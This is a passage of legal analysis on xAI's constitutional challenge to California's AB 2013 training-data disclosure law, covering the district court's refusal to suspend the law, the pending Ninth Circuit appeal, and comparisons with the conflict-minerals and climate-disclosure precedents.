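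xAI has also challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company calls the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

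Much depends on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would need a compelling reason for the law and a rule closely fitted to that reason. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a more relaxed test because the law gives users accurate information about a product.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. He applied an intermediate test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought a customer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical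 data. But he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, under broad headings such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. Vague summaries like this make it easier for xAI to argue that the summaries help nobody. But if California demands more detail, it strengthens xAI's complaint about trade secrets, although the state's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

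The conflict-minerals ruling is a less threatening precedent than it first appears, because that court objected to a label that implied guilt, whereas AB 2013 asks for facts such as the sources and size of a dataset. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court now considering xAI's case, has drawn a possibly similar distinction between two Californian climate laws. White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws* explains that, during an appeal, the court suspended a law that requires companies to discuss their financial risks from climate change but left in force one that requires them to report emissions. A list of datasets is more like an emissions report, though the court has not finally decided either climate case.

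The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could invalidate other disclosure laws, including future ones.

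A narrow ruling could also weaken the law. xAI has challenged it only as it applies to xAI, so if xAI won, other developers would still have to provide their summaries. California's attorney general would then have to decide whether to sue any that didn't, even though he couldn't enforce the law against xAI. SEC staff faced a similar choice after the conflict-minerals case and stopped pursuing reports that the court had allowed them to demand. So far, though, California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor the summaries and enforce the law.
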